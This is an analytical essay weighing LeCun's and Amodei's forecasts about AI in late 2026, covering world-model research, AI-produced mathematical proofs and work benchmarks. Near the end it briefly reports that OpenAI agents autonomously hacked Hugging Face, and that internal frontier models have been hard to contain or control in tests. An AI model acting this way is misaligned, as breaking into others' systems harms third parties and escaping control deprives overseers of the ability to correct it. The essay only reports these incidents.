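The encouraging one is a theorem. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, imagine a world with hidden variables z, such as position and lighting, which a camera scrambles into pictures. They prove that a perfectly trained LeJEPA encoder undoes the scrambling and recovers Qz, the true variables up to a rotation or reflection, if those variables are Gaussian and change in a certain simple way. Suppose each variable has correlation ρ, below 1, between one moment and the next. A linear function of the variables keeps that correlation, while a quadratic one keeps only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. For a representation with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of each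 kind, the correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

Training maximises this sum, so it removes every nonlinear distortion. Planning with the recovered variables is then exactly as good as planning with the true ones, as long as rotating the variables doesn't change the planning objective.

They also prove that, within the class of worlds they study, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. That is a serious restriction, since whether a door is open or shut isn't a Gaussian variable. A rotation can also mix position with lighting in a single number. *DSReg* (October 2026) proposes a way to recover each variable separately, still without reconstructing pictures.

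Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) reported discouraging results in a preprint on *stable-worldmodel*, a set of shared tools and tests. LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time on the standard version of a block-pushing task, but 50.8% of the time on a harder version and 6% when the researchers changed the background colour. An older JEPA model's success rate fell by the same amount, and DINO-WM's fell from 20% to 10%. Changes to the size, shape or colour of the objects usually lowered success rates too.

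This is a problem for JEPA, which is promoted as ignoring irrelevant detail. Its training drops what is unpredictable, but irrelevant detail can be predictable. A background that stays the same colour, for example, is very easy to predict, so the loss doesn't push the encoder to ignore it. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) reduced the damage from such changes in four simulated environments by predicting a whole future trajectory at once instead of one step at a time.

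Better prediction doesn't necessarily bring better planning either. In tests by Maes and colleagues, the size of a model's prediction error was only weakly related to whether its plan succeeded. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026), a personal project that rebuilt LeWorldModel for the game *Super Mario Bros*, found something similar. The model predicted five steps ahead well and could steer Mario to nearby goals, but it couldn't reliably get him over the first major obstacle. When the task was moving a cube with a robot arm, a program that only imitated expert demonstrations succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 72% for LeWorldModel.

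### The rival approach: generating video

Other companies and laboratories build world models that do generate pictures, and some let a person or an AI agent act inside the generated scene. Fortune (2026) reported that the start-up Overworld makes game worlds, such as a spooky forest, that adapt as a character moves through them. Researchers have also used models of this kind to build simulations of games such as Minecraft, so that agents can practise in them and need less experience of the real game.

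Generated video has been less successful for controlling robots. The V-JEPA 2 team adapted Cosmos, an Nvidia video model trained on 20 million hours of video, and used it for planning in one of their two laboratories. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. The team believed this was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so people with more experience of the model might have done better.

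Newer video models still get contact between objects wrong. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark that gives a model the real starting scene and the robot's real movements, then compares the generated video with what happened. In one case the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the video showed it lifting the fruit. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but only 45.4 for the object it was handling. Its visual fidelity score fell from 54 over the first thirty seconds to 27 over complete sequences. The score for GE-Sim 2.0, the most stable of the models O'Shei gives figures for, fell only from 74 to 63.

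These failures fit LeCun's prediction that a model can generate a convincing scene without understanding it. But O'Shei attributes the imaginary grasps to training data in which most grasps succeed, and a JEPA trained on the same data could learn the same bias.

### AMI Labs

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. AMI Labs confirmed its direction in January 2026 and announced $1.03 billion of funding on 9 March, which valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. According to Tech Times, this was reportedly the largest first funding round for any European start-up. The chief executive of AMI Labs is Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the medical AI company Nabla and works from Paris.

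AMI Labs aims to build systems with the four abilities that LeCun says LLMs lack. According to Brown University, he said there in April that within five years, "at the very best", people might be convinced that the field was on a good path to human-level intelligence, but it would not have reached it.

In early June 2026, AMI Labs had about a dozen staff and no product. LeCun co-wrote *LeWorldModel* and both of the May preprints, but all three list him under New York University, and none lists AMI Labs as an author's employer. They show where his research is heading rather than what the company has built. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, singles out AMI Labs as an example of secrecy in the field. Such secrecy would conflict with LeCun's view, which he repeated to Manyika, that unpublished work isn't research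 because its authors can fool themselves.

### Do language models already contain a world model?

If predicting the next token already produces a world model inside an LLM, LeCun's separate architecture may be unnecessary. The classic evidence that it does is Othello-GPT, an experiment that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2022. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves, although it was never given the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second network on the first one's internal activity, and it identified with high accuracy which squares held black or white discs. When they altered that activity to change a disc, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. So the model had formed some internal representation of the board and was using it to predict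 moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They argued that a model that has really learned how a world works should apply that knowledge to new tasks after seeing only a few examples. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never encountered, then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force falls with the square of the distance. The model's forces instead followed a nonsensical law that differed between samples of data.

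Vafa and colleagues also found a limit to the Othello result. When they adapted Othello models to new tasks, the models tended to rely on which moves were legal rather than on the full position. That is enough to play legally, but not to distinguish between different boards that allow the same moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the orbit model had failed. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the model had only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it couldn't learn a law that depends on distance. In simpler experiments, adding more data eventually helped less and less, while using far fewer bins helped greatly.

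Liu and colleagues then gave the transformer coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to its training inputs so that it would learn to tolerate its own errors. With these changes, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, which are all that Newton's law requires, its internal activity came to represent gravitational forces.

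Both sides can cite this result. The network was an ordinary transformer that predicted the next position, so learning a physical law didn't require JEPA. But the successful version had no tokens and almost no memory of earlier steps, whereas LLMs rely on both, and more data alone had not fixed the original. These were also small models trained only on orbits. An LLM is trained on thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law and can apply it without rediscovering it, so the experiments bear mainly on whether a model would learn laws that nobody has written down through prediction alone.

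## How do the two forecasts stand in December 2026?

LeCun's most testable claim has failed, and Amodei's country of geniuses hasn't arrived, at least in public. In March 2025 LeCun said that language models would have enormous memories but couldn't invent solutions to new problems. Between May and November 2026, systems built on language models solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including one that had been open since 1859.

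### The mathematical proofs

The series of mathematical results began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes that problem as somewhat famous. In July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture (*A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Smithsonian magazine). In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems, including one in Ramsey theory that the mathematician Timothy Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime.

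Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, still doubted that LLMs were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, they would be producing far more results, because they work so fast. Two months later, according to Williams, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

The autumn's results came from several fields:

- On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, as Dan Kagan-Kans noted in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).
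- In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The start-up's system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).
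- On 24 November OpenAI released what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), treats as answers to the two big open problems in optimisation. One is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

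The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest of these results for LeCun to explain. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of ½. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof that he and Claude had been working on together since early October.

Alpöge started from an analogy. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in a different setting, function fields, and one of their proofs uses a function that vanishes many times over at the same point. Whole numbers seemed to offer nothing similar, because that would require something like differentiating a whole number. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising case, where he and Claude looked at chaining operations called theta lifts, each imitating one more repeated zero. Claude suggested making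 the chain about √x lifts long for a sum over the primes up to x, which is about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion.

An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps:

1. The chains of lifts, with other tools from number theory, give an upper bound. Certain combinations of sums over the primes, with their expected size subtracted, stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for any small ε. The bound holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), and Y can be as large as one likes.
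2. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would be incompatible with that bound, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, so none has a real part below ½ either.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean instead of a conventional paper. Williams thinks that's probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Volunteers checked it in about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one. They then ran several proof checkers on it, two of which come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument.

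Only three months earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had failed at the same problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member told it to seriously attempt the hypothesis, and how it instead improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis.

### Could this still be retrieval?

Claude had no finished proof to retrieve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alessandro Masullo has written a separate 940-page manuscript without AI, but that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize the problem partly because a proof should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams adds that the proof is still too long and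 rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

For decades, people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would show AI had become dangerously capable. So LeCun also can't easily say that AI companies advertise whichever famous problems happen to be easy for their models. That suspicion was reasonable for the earlier results, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky admits in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

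Some of the other results are weaker evidence of invention. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the five experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof wrote that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. In September OpenAI solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, while Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about where the proof came from, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.

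LeCun's best defence is the human contribution. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in handling AI and how much from better models and more computation. Alpöge chose the problem and supplied the analogy, which fits LeCun's view that LLMs are worst at finding the right question. But Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages, so he can hardly have supplied all of it himself.

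LeCun does not appear to have commented on the Riemann proof. He had already granted in Seoul in October that AI can prove theorems. In an interview that 凤凰网 reported ten days after Alpöge's announcement, he repeated his older argument about text and a child's eyesight, which the proofs don't affect. The same report links his view to a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that LLMs can't replace human genius because they lack creative leaps. Zahavy's argument is much closer to what LeCun said in 2025, and it now looks wrong for mathematics.

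### Are these systems still LLMs?

LeCun can answer that none of these systems is simply a scaled-up LLM, since he doesn't count systems that search as pure LLMs. Claude is a language model trained further with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and in the Riemann work a mathematician also chose which directions to pursue and a proof checker tested the result.

That answer lets LeCun maintain his claim that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". These proofs don't show that a network trained only to continue text could have found any of them in a single pass.

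LeCun's claim about invention described the assistants that people would soon be using. The systems people now call LLMs can invent solutions, at least in mathematics, which contradicts that claim. If he excludes these systems because they reason at length and learn from rewards, his prediction covers only a product that hardly anyone still builds.

The answer also gives little support to LeCun's own programme. He told Manyika that generating possible steps and pruning the bad ones is an idea from the 1960s, although the methods for training such systems are newer. Developers therefore added mostly search and reinforcement learning to text prediction, and they didn't need a JEPA. Claude may have formed some internal model of the mathematical objects it works with, as Othello-GPT did of its board, but if so, it did this without the architecture LeCun considers necessary.

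Amodei's forecast doesn't depend on the definition, because he allowed for other architectures and kinds of training. The bigger risk to his forecast is that mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Williams thinks we might instead get models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

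### Amodei's six properties

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is extraordinary progress for thirteen months, but Fable 5.2's work still fell short on nearly three projects in five, and a freelancer with that record would struggle to find clients.

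Models do better at choosing experiments in AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended research tasks to Opus 5.5 and to 24 recruited experts. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Deciding what to try next is close to LeCun's third kind of intellectual work, asking the right question, though people set the broader question in each task.

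In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure deserves more caution because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people were still supervising the work. Amodei has warned against reading too much into such percentages. He told Patel that having AI write 90% of the lines of code is "a very weak criterion", a long way from having it do 90% of a software engineer's tasks, and further still from needing 90% fewer engineers.

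The table compares each property with the best public evidence.

| Amodei's property | Evidence in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Solves famous open problems in mathematics; the evidence for biology and novels is much weaker | Partly met |
| Uses all of a remote worker's interfaces better than the most capable humans | Matches a hired professional on 41.3% of freelance projects | Partly met |
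| Carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself | Found the Aaronson–Ambainis proof on the third day of a run; people still supervise Claude's research at Anthropic | Partly met |
| Controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Handles software tools well; robots remain unreliable | Partly met |
| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Writes far faster than any person; the possible number of copies of the strongest models is not public | Partly met |
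| Copies work separately or collaborate as people do | Separate work is routine; in TasteVal, one model directed a coding agent | Partly met |

The verdicts are identical, but the results behind them differ widely. In mathematics, AI has probably already passed the level Amodei described, since few Nobel laureates or Fields medallists have a record that compares with AI's in 2026. The second property is the furthest from being met, because Amodei's standard is the most capable humans, while the Remote Labor Index only measures whether AI's work is as good as that of the professional who did the job.

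OpenAI's agents also gave an unwelcome demonstration of the third property in July, when they autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, they carried out a difficult task in a real computer network, which is hard to reconcile with his view that LLMs can't plan.

The table may underestimate what already exists. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The report doesn't show that any of these models has all six properties, but some of the year's mathematics did come from models the public can't use.

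Amodei hasn't claimed that his forecast has come true. In February he told Patel that models were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and had gone beyond that in code, but were still uneven. In June he still placed powerful AI in the future, and his remarks in September imply that the summer's results hadn't changed his mind.

### Cars, robots and cats

LeCun's case is much stronger about the physical world. His standard examples are self-driving cars, household robots and cats, which he used again in a post on 4 July 2026. He told Manyika that even nonhuman animals are "really smart", and that current AI doesn't come close to them in understanding the physical world or in planning.

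Cars are the least convincing of these examples. In 2025 Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so machines can drive. But its cars operated only in fixed service areas and depended on years of engineering, so they aren't evidence against LeCun's point about how quickly teenagers learn to drive.

Household robots are better evidence for LeCun. Even with help, V-JEPA 2 failed to pick up and place a cup in one attempt out of five, which is too unreliable for household use. But V-JEPA 2 is LeCun's own kind of world model, so its failures show that the problem is hard but don't show that LLMs are the reason.

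Such failures count much less against Amodei's forecast of a country of geniuses, because it doesn't require the models to have bodies. A model could meet his fourth property by running a laboratory's automated pipettes, even if it couldn't fold a shirt.

The physical gap could still matter indirectly to Amodei's forecast. His first property includes biology and engineering, where a good design has to work outside the computer. According to 凤凰网, Zahavy proposes letting AI build physical intuition in simulated environments before it derives formulas or writes code. Judging by the proofs, mathematics doesn't seem to require this. It is much less clear whether designing a jet engine does, and the results of 2026 provide little evidence on that question.

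### The dates

LeCun's forecast that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within two years runs until 19 March 2027. It will probably come true on his definition, which requires competent household robots, because those are unlikely to arrive in the next three and a half months. His dismissal of the country of geniuses in the same answer is more likely to prove wrong, because that wouldn't require robots.

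Sceptical forecasts did poorly in 2026. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, Williams reports, and expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold in thirteen months. Another rise of that size would take the score from 41.3% to about 95% by the end of 2027. Progress may well slow before then, since the remaining projects are presumably harder, but the possibility of such a rise makes the current score less reassuring for LeCun than it looks.

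Anthropic's official forecast period of late 2026 or early 2027 has begun, and the company looks likely to miss it, judging by the public evidence. Unreleased models make this harder to judge. If a company built a system with all six properties in February and kept it for internal use, LeCun's forecast would have failed, but outsiders could not confirm it.

Amodei said only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Its absence in December 2026 doesn't refute that statement, although it does show that people who treated 2026 as his prediction expected too much. His later statements are easier to hold him to, especially the roughly even odds he gave for its arrival by early 2029.

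If AI companies deliberately slowed down, as Amodei now advocates, powerful AI could miss his dates without that being evidence for LeCun's view of LLMs. There was little sign of a slowdown in November, when ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.
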